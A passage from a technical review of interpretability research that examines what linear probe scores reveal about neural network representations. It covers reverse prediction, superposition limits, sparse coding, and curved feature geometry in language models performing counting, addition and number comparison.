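Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a general version for properties that vary smoothly enough with the input. Suppose a researcher wants to predict k properties from d random features. Let K be the largest value a feature can take, and let B measure how complicated the properties are for features of this type. A linear probe with a mean squared error of at most ε then exists with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

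d ≥ kK²B² / (εδ).

In the proof, each property is a weighted average over all possible random features. A layer with d random features is a sample of them, so the expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. With enough features, a high probe score is therefore guaranteed and gives no information about training. The theorem doesn't establish whether the few hundred or few thousand activations in a real layer are enough.

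### Three further measurements

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of network that give high probe scores. In a "linear world model", the activations are a weighted sum of the properties plus a small remainder, so the properties account for most of the variation. In a "kernel machine", a linear probe can also find the properties, but they take up a small part of a much larger and often curved representation. Three measurements are meant to tell these cases apart.

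The simplest is reverse prediction. An ordinary probe predicts the properties z from the activations f, and its score is the forward R². The reverse R² comes from a linear regression in the other direction:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²,

where W and μ are the weights and constants that fit best. Suppose two of a layer's 100 activations each store one property, and the other 98 vary just as much but are unrelated to either. The forward R² is 1 because a probe can read the two relevant activations, but the reverse R² is only 0.02.

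The reverse R² may be unable to reach 1 even when the arrangement is perfect. With r independent properties, it cannot exceed the share of the variance in the first r principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report the reverse R² as a fraction of this maximum.

Spectral concentration measures whether the properties lie in those leading components. The researcher keeps only the top r components, rescales them to equal variance, and recalculates the reverse R². A score near 1 means the representation's main directions are linear functions of the properties.

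The third test is transfer, in which the researcher trains a probe under one condition, such as one drawing style, and tests it under another. A linear world model should pass all three tests, so failing any of them can rule one out, but passing all three doesn't establish one.

In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues passed two numbers through 256 random cosine functions and then through a two-layer network. They trained some networks to recover the numbers through a linear readout and left others with random weights. With 1,024 units, the forward R² was about 1 in every case. The reverse R² was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay, 0.78 for networks trained without it, and about 0.2 for random networks. Weight decay probably pushes the numbers into directions with more variation, because it penalises large weights and reading a number from a direction with little variation requires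 them.

The other two measurements distinguished trained networks from random ones less well at this size. Random networks reached a spectral concentration of 0.71, and their probes scored close to those of trained networks on numbers outside the range used for fitting.

### An image model and cartoon scenes

Kutluozen and colleagues then studied DINOv3, an image model from Meta that learns without labels. They generated cartoon scenes of four people and two animals in two styles, underwater and Wild West. They tried to recover the 12 coordinates that set the figures' positions. The table compares the trained model with random initialisations of the same architecture, each with 768 activations per image.

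| Measurement | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty on probe weights | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a fraction of its maximum | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation after transfer to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The random network scores well below DINOv3 on the ordinary probe, so 768 random features are not enough to explain DINOv3's score. The size of the gap depends on the probe's settings, because random activations vary less and a fixed penalty on large weights affects them more. Comparing the two networks with only the fixed penalty would have overestimated how much training added to the forward score.

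The reverse R² of 0.18 means that the positions account for less than a fifth of the variation in DINOv3's activations. This is unsurprising, because the model has to represent much more than the positions of cartoon figures. Within the DINOv3 family, the forward R² rose from 0.86 in the smallest model tested to 0.91 in the largest, while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Larger models evidently had richer representations, in which the positions made up a smaller share.

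All six image transformers tested on these scenes had a higher reverse R² than their random versions. Kutluozen and colleagues consider transfer between styles the strongest sign that training had produced something real, because DINOv3's lead over its random version did not shrink when the style changed. But the correlations for CLIP were 0.34 when trained and 0.31 when random, so transfer did not reliably separate trained networks from random ones.

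On simpler images, a random network can have a higher reverse R² than a trained one. With 3D Shapes, a dataset of single objects in a plain room, both versions of DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.96, but the reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained model and 0.67 for the random one. This is probably because size and colour account for most of the variation in the pixels. The raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84, and a random network that stays close to its input preserves much of this structure.

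The comparison also depends on how the researcher encodes the properties. The standard version represented angles and other repeating properties by a sine and a cosine, and left out categories such as object type. When Kutluozen and colleagues instead numbered every property's values in order, the trained model moved slightly ahead of the random one on 3D Shapes.

### Variance and importance

Reverse prediction and spectral concentration both use variance to measure a property's place in a representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, give good reason to doubt that measure. They trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd, a larger version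 of the four-point problem. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even for lists they had not seen.

They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each property explained, which is the reverse R² for a single property. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that depended only on the easy property.

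The network nevertheless relied on the small share. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activation patterns for the two values of the hard property and added it to the activations. This reversed the network's answer about the hard property without changing its answer about the easy one. Reversing the hard answer also took a much smaller change to the activations than reversing the easy one.

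Several factors affected a property's share of the variance but had little to do with its role in the output. Properties took up more variance if the network learned them first, or if they were present in half of the training examples rather than a tenth. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap between it and the easy one. Easy properties usually took up more variance, but in one experiment with residual networks, a common type of image classifier, an object's shape took up more than its colour, although shape was harder to learn.

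The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The network trained without weight decay had a reverse R² of 0.78, but its forward R² was 1 and its probes worked equally well outside the range used for fitting. They expect directions from representations with low scores to work less well for steering a network in new conditions, but they didn't test this. Until someone does, a low reverse R² is evidence that the probed properties don't dominate a representation, but only weak evidence that a network represents them poorly.

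Kutluozen and colleagues admit that curved codes are a particular difficulty. A network can represent a property faithfully along a curve and still score low, because both measurements are linear. If twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle, the month's number from 1 to 12 gives a reverse R² of about 0.31, even when the activations contain nothing else. The sine and cosine of the month's angle give a reverse R² of 1, but a researcher would have to know about the circle to choose them. Twelve separate labels, one for each month, also give 1, but they would give the same score for twelve unrelated clumps. Researchers can therefore use reverse prediction to confirm a shape they already suspect, but not to discover one.

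Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how weakly a representation's format can be related to its function. This kind of encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step is systematic, but the intermediate values are designed to be unreadable. These schemes are slow, though, and pressure for efficiency may push trained networks towards simpler codes.

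Ignoring variance altogether would not solve the problem, because much of the variation in a network is noise. In the network with the easy and hard properties, the last hidden layer feeds two outputs, so only two of its dimensions affect what the network does.

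## What a low probe score leaves open

A linear probe can fail on a concept even when the network stores it along one fixed direction, because the probe may also pick up other active concepts whose directions overlap with that one. Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a layer needs to prevent this overlap from causing errors, and the number is much larger for linear probes than for some non-linear methods.

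### How other features disturb a reading

In their framework, a text has m features with values z₁ to z_m, and at most k of these values are non-zero. The layer's d activations are f = Az, where the columns of the matrix A are the features' representation vectors a₁ to a_m. A linear probe for feature i has a vector of its own, bᵢ, and outputs

bᵢ·f = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. For an accurate reading, bᵢ·aᵢ must be close to 1 and the interference must stay small.

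Two representation vectors can overlap without causing interference. Suppose a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A probe that points along the "cat" vector outputs z_cat + 0.6 z_happy, so it outputs 0.6 for a happy text without a cat. The probe (1, −0.75) outputs exactly z_cat, because its dot product with the "happy" vector is zero. If the two features are independent, the difference-of-means method finds the first probe, while a regression can find the second. A low probe score may therefore come from how the researcher fitted the weights. Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's best probe vector can be almost perpendicular to its representation vector.

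When there are more features than dimensions, a probe usually cannot avoid all the others. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, five features pointed to the corners of a pentagon in a plane. Number them in order around the pentagon, give each a value of 0 or 1, and point a probe along feature 1:

| Active features | Probe output | Is feature 1 active? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| 2 | 0.31 | no |
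| 2 and 5 | 0.62 | no |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | yes |

A threshold of 0.5 works when only one feature is active at a time. If two can be active, no linear probe works at any threshold. The point for features 2 and 5 lies inside the triangle whose corners are feature 1 alone, features 1 and 3, and features 1 and 4, and no straight line can separate a point inside a triangle from all three corners. Yet the 16 combinations of at most two features all give different points, so a lookup table could identify every feature without error.

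The choice of score can also make a feature look absent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension, so that the activation is h = z₁ − z₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The best linear prediction of z₁ has an R² of 1/2, however rare the features are. Replacing negative values of h with zero gives an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.99 when p is 1%. But at that frequency h itself has an AUROC of 0.995, because it is almost always higher for inputs with z₁ = 1 than for inputs with z₁ = 0.

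### How many dimensions are enough

Compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives the answer for non-linear recovery. One standard method, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activations. For a suitable matrix A, it exactly recovers every list with at most k active features when d is a constant times k log(m/k). This is possible because two such lists differ in at most 2k entries, and a suitable A never turns a nonzero difference that sparse into zero, so no two of them produce the same activations.

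Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active at once, about k² log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to read every feature to within a fixed error ε. They choose the representation vectors at random and use each one as its own probe. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and with this many dimensions the inner product of every pair is below ε/k. The active features therefore add less than ε of interference to each reading.

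They also prove that linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, even with the best possible choice of vectors. The argument has four steps:

1. Put the products bᵢ·aⱼ in an m-by-m table. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank is at most d.
2. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with such a diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, any large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
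3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, turns this into a count of interfering pairs. There are so many that some probe must respond to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. With those k features fully active, the probe's output exceeds ε although its own feature is off.

Both requirements grow only with the logarithm of m, so a layer can store exponentially many features either way, but the number that can be active at once differs. The same lower bound holds when features are either on or off and probes compare their output with a threshold. Adding a constant and an increasing activation function doesn't lower the bound, so a single neuron in the next layer faces the same limit as a linear probe. Several layers together might avoid this limit. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*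 (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse recovery.

### A million concepts in one layer

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put numbers into these formulas. With a million concepts (m), 100 of them active at once (k), the formula for non-linear recovery, k log(m/k), gives about 920, and the formula for linear probes, (k²/log k) log(m/k), gives about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 activations, which is enough for non-linear recovery but far too few for linear probes.

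These figures leave out the constants in the bounds. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, non-linear recovery began to work at about twice the number of dimensions the bare formula gives. That would raise 920 to about 1,840, which still fits. The figure of 20,000 is much less certain. The proof for reading feature values applies only if the allowed error ε is greater than √5 k^1.5/√m, which is 2.24 here. A probe that always outputs zero is never wrong by more than 1, so the proof gives no useful guarantee here. The version for thresholds has a looser condition, k < √m, but its constant is also unknown. With its constants restored and an allowed error of 0.5, the random construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions, which is more than the number of concepts.

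The k² bound also covers the worst case, in which the active concepts happen to be the ones that interfere most with a probe. Vompa instead fixes one set of active features and assumes that the representation vectors point in random directions. Interference from different features then partly cancels. Without noise, every feature's reading is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

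d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The number of dimensions required now grows in proportion to k. For the million concepts, with an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, it is about 15,300. The guarantee covers only 26 active concepts in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, but the formula is conservative, so the layer may support more.

Getting one probe right is much easier than getting a million right at once. In 4,096 random dimensions, 100 fully active concepts produce interference of typical size √(100/4,096), or 0.16. If the interference follows a bell curve, a threshold of 0.5 gives the wrong answer about 0.07% of the time, so a probe for one concept would be 99.9% accurate on a balanced test set. Running such probes for all million concepts on one text would produce nearly 700 false alarms alongside the 100 concepts actually present. Random interference of this size is therefore a good reason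 to doubt a complete list of concepts read off with linear probes, but a poor explanation for a single probe that scores 60% on a balanced test.

The directions a trained network gives to features depend partly on which features occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage. Words that often occur together received overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". This helped reconstruction because the words tend to appear in the same passages. The arrangement also depended on the width of the layer. For twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions placed the features on a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions placed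 them in opposite pairs, the arrangement that limits a linear probe's R².

Linear probes may therefore do much better on ordinary text than in the worst case. But a probe that benefits from familiar combinations can fail on unusual ones, such as Vompa's example, "Christmas in July."

### New combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied this failure in a case small enough to solve by hand. Three concepts have values between 0 and 1, at most two are active at a time, and the layer has two dimensions. The label indicates whether concept 1 is above 0.5. In the training data, concept 1 appears with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never appear together.

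Suppose the representation vectors are (2, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), and call the two activations x and y. The probe x + y/√3 outputs 2z₁ − z₃, because concept 2 cancels. In training, z₃ is zero whenever concept 1 is active, so a threshold of 1 classifies every training example correctly. But if z₁ is 0.8 and z₃ is 0.9, the output is 0.7, and the probe misses concept 1 even though z₁ is well above 0.5. If the values of z₁ and z₃ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe's accuracy when both concepts are active is 75%, and it errs only by missing concept 1.

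The activations still determine the answer. The three vectors divide the plane into three wedges, one for each pair of concepts. The wedge containing a point shows which two concepts are active, and two equations then give their values. No single straight boundary is correct in every wedge.

Sparse coding does the same in higher dimensions. Given a dictionary W of representation vectors, it finds a short list of values h for each activation vector y by minimising

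½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in h and λ sets how strongly the method favours short lists. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used an algorithm called FISTA. It starts with every value at zero, changes the values to reduce the reconstruction error, shrinks them all towards zero so that small ones vanish, and repeats. Because it solves each input from scratch, it does not matter which concepts appeared together in training, provided that the dictionary is right.

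The experiment used 50 to 10,000 artificial concepts with random representation vectors. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the second half in testing. Every method used the same kind of linear classifier to predict whether the value of concept 1 was above 0.5. On the new combinations, FISTA with the true dictionary had an accuracy of about 0.97 at every size, compared with 0.5 for chance. With up to 500 concepts, FISTA with a dictionary learned from the activations reached 0.92, and a linear probe on the activations themselves reached 0.83. In a separate test with 100 concepts, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, FISTA with a learned dictionary reached 0.88 and the linear probe 0.68 once there were at least 1,000 training examples.

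### Learning the dictionary

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, and learning a dictionary was the main obstacle in these experiments. Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary together with an encoder that estimates the feature values in a single pass. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with FISTA but kept the dictionary, the average correlation between recovered and true concept values stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. A dictionary learned by alternating between FISTA and updates to the vectors gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.95. One type of sparse autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of features active, also found good directions for 100 concepts. No method found good directions for 5,000 concepts. The learned vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, and the linear probe predicted the label better than sparse coding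 with a learned dictionary. In these experiments, the advice in the paper's title therefore holds only for small numbers of concepts.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a more hopeful view of larger dictionaries. It proves that if activations are sparse sums of fixed features and certain conditions on the data hold, larger dictionaries should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. In two large models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary up to size 131,072. Between 26% and 59% of features also matched across dictionaries trained on different kinds of text.

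This is good evidence that much of what the dictionaries contain is stable, but weaker evidence that the features are the right ones, because there was no true list to compare them with. The proof also assumes that training brings the reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible, and the artificial experiments suggest that training may not find the right directions when there are thousands of concepts.

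The tests on real language models leave the question about new combinations open. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on eight text-classification datasets, including job biographies, product reviews and news. The table shows average test accuracy.

| Model | Dictionary size | Sparse coding, learned dictionary (%) | Sparse autoencoder (%) | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |
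| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

Sparse coding beat the linear probe by 0.17 percentage points on each model, and on Gemma it was ahead on six of the eight datasets. These datasets withhold no combination of concepts from training, and the researchers know of no public benchmark that does so for natural text. The results show that per-input sparse coding is practical with dictionaries of this size, but they provide no evidence that linear probes on language models fail in the way the artificial experiments predict.

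Vompa tested step-by-step recovery by replacing a model's activations with reconstructions from 32 features. On Qwen3-4B, reconstructions from a single-pass encoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. Reconstructions from an encoder that found one feature at a time, subtracting each before finding the next, raised it by 0.041. Another iterative method worked better than the single-pass encoder on an image model but not on Qwen, so the gain depends on the algorithm and the model.

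### Errors in the labels and the set-up

Many low scores have simpler causes, such as bad labels. If a balanced test set has 10% of its labels flipped at random, even a perfect probe has an expected accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.90. Real label errors tend to be systematic. In the data for *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), grading marked some correct answers as wrong because the model had written "true" for "yes", or because the reference answer to a true-or-false question was a letter. Labels can also be accurate but describe the wrong variable, as the labels "black" and "white" did for Othello-GPT.

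A probe may also score low because it is in the wrong place. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares each probe with null probes trained on shuffled labels. Probes placed before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical scored within about three percentage points of the null probes, as expected, because a model that reads from left to right has not yet reached the error. A researcher who probed only that position would wrongly conclude that the model does not represent grammaticality.

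*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes two technical errors in probes for conflicts between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge. In the first, the software inserted the start-of-text marker twice. The probe's AUROC on a Mistral model was 0.534, close to chance, and retraining the probe gave the same value. Removing the extra marker changed the score, but the researchers had no null probes for this model and so did not interpret the new result.

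The second error was in how the data was split into training and test sets. The examples came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels, and a random split often put one member of a pair in each set. The probe gave the test example its twin's label, so accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping each pair in the same set raised that layer's accuracy to 0.56, and the best layer reached about 0.88.

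### Telling the causes apart

It makes sense to rule out technical errors first. A researcher can run the same code on a property that is certainly present, such as which word is at the probed position. If that probe also performs at chance, the set-up is probably at fault. Accuracy well below chance suggests a faulty data split. Reading the examples that the probe gets confidently wrong can expose bad labels, and repeating the probe at every layer and at several positions shows whether the original layer or position was a poor choice.

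A probe can also miss a property because it was trained on too few examples. Flexible probes are especially prone to this, as Hai and Li found. To check for it, a researcher can train the probe on a quarter, half and all of the examples. If the score on new data is still rising, more data would probably help.

If the score has levelled off, linear probes may be too weak to extract the information. A more flexible probe that scores higher on new data, and clearly higher than it does on control tasks, is evidence that the information is there. If the researcher can label other concepts in the text, withholding some combinations of concepts from training and testing the probe on them will show whether it relies on the combinations it saw in training.

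Training a separate probe for each value of a suspected second concept can distinguish interference from a product of two features. If the second concept only interferes, it shifts the probe's output by a fixed amount, so the same direction works in both groups with a different threshold. If the label is a product, as in the four-point example, a linear probe works well within each group, but its direction reverses between groups. In Othello-GPT, training linear probes for black and white separately on odd and even moves would have revealed such a reversal, but a researcher would have needed to suspect already that it mattered whose turn it was.

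## Whether models use the curves in their computations

A network can represent a concept along a curve but use only one straight direction through it. Suppose a model stores a number z as the point (z, z²), so that the points form a parabola. If later layers use only the first coordinate, the curvature doesn't affect the output, and a linear probe for z captures everything those layers use. If they also use the second coordinate, the same probe can score just as well but miss part of the computation. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give examples of both cases, in different tasks.

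### Counting characters to the end of a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts where such lines break. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how long each line is. In one example the limit is 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and the word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model predicts a line break.

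A linear probe on an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. The model uses this curve as follows:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Each head in the first layer writes almost along a straight line, but the sum of their outputs is curved.
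2. At each line break, the model stores the width of the line it has just finished, on a similar curve.
3. "Boundary heads" compare the current count with that width. Their weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A boundary head therefore responds when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.
4. Several boundary heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of the heads' outputs tells them apart.
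5. The model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. These two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so one flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

The third step would fail if the model represented the count and the width along straight lines. An attention head scores a pair of tokens with an inner product, so if the count i and the width k each lay along a single direction, the score would be proportional to i × k. It would keep growing with k instead of peaking where the two nearly match. If they lie on a circle at angles θᵢ and θₖ, a rotation by φ gives a score of cos(θₖ − θᵢ − φ), which peaks when the width exceeds the count by an amount set by φ.

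Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by editing the model's activations. Deleting the six dimensions hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, editing only those six dimensions, by replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, was enough to change the prediction. These edits changed all six dimensions, including the best straight direction through them, so they do not show that the curvature matters.

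The weights of the boundary heads are better evidence. Before a boundary head's matrices act, the vectors for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the vectors for a count and a slightly larger width have a similarity close to 1. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

The bend in the curve does little to make the character count easier to read. Probes that chose among all 150 possible counts were typically off by 5 characters, about the error that an R² of 0.985 implies for the linear probe. A linear probe does not show how the model compares two counts. Gurnee and colleagues began with one-dimensional probes and made little progress until a sparse dictionary of features led them to the curve.

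### Adding numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number *a* as a weighted sum of nine functions: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. These functions describe a generalised helix, with one straight direction and four circles. A number's position on the *T* = 10 circle, for example, depends only on its last digit.

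To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on a problem such as a′ + b and replaced its activation for a′ with the helix's approximation of the activation for a. They then measured how much the score of the answer to a + b rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer for the helix and several alternatives, as a percentage of the largest rise from inserting the whole real activation for a. Like the helix, the principal components and the polynomial have nine dimensions or terms.

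| Task | Helix (%) | Circles only (%) | Polynomial (%) | Principal components (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86 | 82 | 37 | 74 |
| a − 23 | 95 | 88 | 39 | 83 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83 | 78 | 83 | 96 |
| a × 1.5 | 66 | 62 | 62 | 85 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113 | 114 | 90 | 102 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68 | 65 | 44 | 71 |

For addition, the circles alone had most of the effect of the whole activation. The polynomial, which contains the straight direction, had less than half. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect, so flexibility alone does not explain the effect of the correctly ordered helix. But the correctly ordered helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the simple equation, so GPT-J probably uses other structure for those tasks.

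Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with a "Clock" algorithm:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

On the last-digit circle, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 8 sits at 288 degrees and 7 at 252. These angles add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180 degrees, where the digit 5 sits. Distinguishing 15 from 25 or 95 requires the other circles and the straight direction.

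The third step is the least certain. Adding two angles requires products of coordinates, as in cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in GPT-J. They did show that the important neurons' activity varies periodically with a, b and a + b. When they replaced those neurons' inputs with periodic approximations, the model performed roughly 75% as well as it did with the real inputs. The helix for a + b also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, so Llama may add differently.

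The paper also tested whether a linear representation would be precise enough for addition. A linear fit to GPT-J's number representations had an R² of 0.997, but adding two numbers read from the fit gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. For the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6. Two such errors combine to about 2.2, but the sum must be within 0.5 of the correct answer. If the errors are normally distributed, that happens about 18% of the time. A representation can therefore get a nearly perfect probe score and still be far too imprecise for exact addition.

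### Adding months without the circle of months

Feucht and colleagues give a more detailed account of addition in Llama 3.1 8B that also covers months, weekdays and hours. At the last token, Llama computes a sum such as 6 + 8 and then converts it to a month. The sum is already present at layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle of months there until layers 22 to 25.

That search covered only the five directions with the most variation, so it is weak evidence on its own that the circle is absent. The transplants are stronger evidence. If Llama added by rotating around a circle of months, sums of 3 and 15 would give the same state, because both mean March. But when Feucht and colleagues moved the states into ordinary addition problems, the two states produced different numbers. Even when Llama had answered a question about months wrongly, in 63% of the transplants it had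 computed the right sum and then failed to convert it to the right month.

The sum itself lies on the circles used for ordinary decimal numbers, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition problems to find the sine and cosine for each period, then used the probes to change Llama's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to get clear results, which suggests that these features alone may not determine the answer.

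Much of the calculation takes place in 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the total there. Switching these off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Two of the neurons, for instance, deal with whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model's predictions spread to neighbouring numbers.

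Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the activations. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one factor from the starting point and the other from the number to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark expected this kind of multiplication in GPT-J but could not find it. But in plain addition problems, both factors in all 28 neurons depend on both numbers, so the neurons only partly match the trigonometric formula.

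### Steering along the curve

The circle of months does matter later in the same model. Wurgaft and colleagues edited the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 28 of 32, after the addition. They compared the model's output at 50 points along each path with a curve fitted to its normal output probabilities. The table shows the average distance from that curve. A smaller distance means the output is more natural.

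| Concept | Path along the fitted curve | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path through normal output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found for months of the year followed the fitted curve with an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.32 for a straight path. The match was weaker for age, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the straight path.

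These results show that one direction is not enough to control the answer, but later layers could still read the ring linearly. For twelve months evenly spaced around the ring, they could compute each month's score as a weighted sum and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax. On the straight path from January to July, January would have the highest score until the centre, where all twelve are equal, and July would have the highest score after that, so the answer would jump as it did in the experiment. On a path around the ring, each month would have the highest score in turn. Describing this readout correctly would take a set of twelve linear probes rather than a single one.

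In all of these tasks, the answer was the concept itself. Wurgaft and colleagues leave for future work the harder test of steering an intermediate quantity that a model uses to compute a different answer. This test matters because the findings of Feucht and colleagues show that a curve that controls the answer at layer 28 may play no part in the calculation at layer 18.

### Comparing numbers along a line

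The clearest evidence for a straight readout comes from Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, for the larger of two two-digit numbers, which it gets right for every pair. The model's representations of numbers lie on a curve, but one direction through the curve turned out to be enough to control the comparison. The algorithm they describe has five steps:

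1. At the first number, layer 13 stores its size along a direction u. The position along u grows roughly with the logarithm of the number.
2. One attention head in layer 14 copies this value to the second number's position, along a new direction v₁.
3. The second number's size already lies there along another direction, v₂, which is almost perpendicular to v₁. The sum of the two values is a point in a plane, and a straight line in that plane separates the cases in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is.
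4. Neurons in the MLP of layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges.
5. Neurons in the next layer combine these local results and record which position holds the larger number. The model then gives the number in that position as its answer.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the account by transplanting parts of the activations between prompts. For example, the model normally answers 61 when it compares 12 with 61. When they replaced the value along u at the 12 with the value from a prompt that compared 99 with 61, the model answered 12, because the edit had made the first position look larger without changing the number stored there. The table shows how often such transplants gave the predicted answer, judged by its first digit.

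| Part transplanted | First number changed (%) | Second number changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in layer 13 (u or v₂) | 94.0 | 79.0 |
| Whole activation in layer 13 | 7.2 | 98.0 |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂ in layer 14 | 81.0 | 94.8 |
| Whole activation in layer 14 | 82.5 | 98.5 |

The plane in layer 14 worked almost as well as the whole 3,584-dimensional activation, so the curved remainder added little. The result for u needs more caution. Transplanting u alone succeeded 94% of the time, but transplanting the whole activation, which includes u, succeeded only 7%. An interpretability illusion of the kind Makelov and colleagues described can produce this pattern, since the search for u rewarded any direction that changed the answer. The pattern may instead arise because Qwen splits numbers into digits and the transplant replaced only the activation at the second digit.

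The result for v₂ does not have this weakness, because v₂ is the direction along which the activations vary most, and Hindupur and colleagues found it without looking at the model's answers. They also identified 12 neurons that carry out the comparison, and holding these fixed made the transplants in the plane much less effective. Still, they claim only that the straight directions are sufficient to change the answer, and the model might be able to compute the answer without them.

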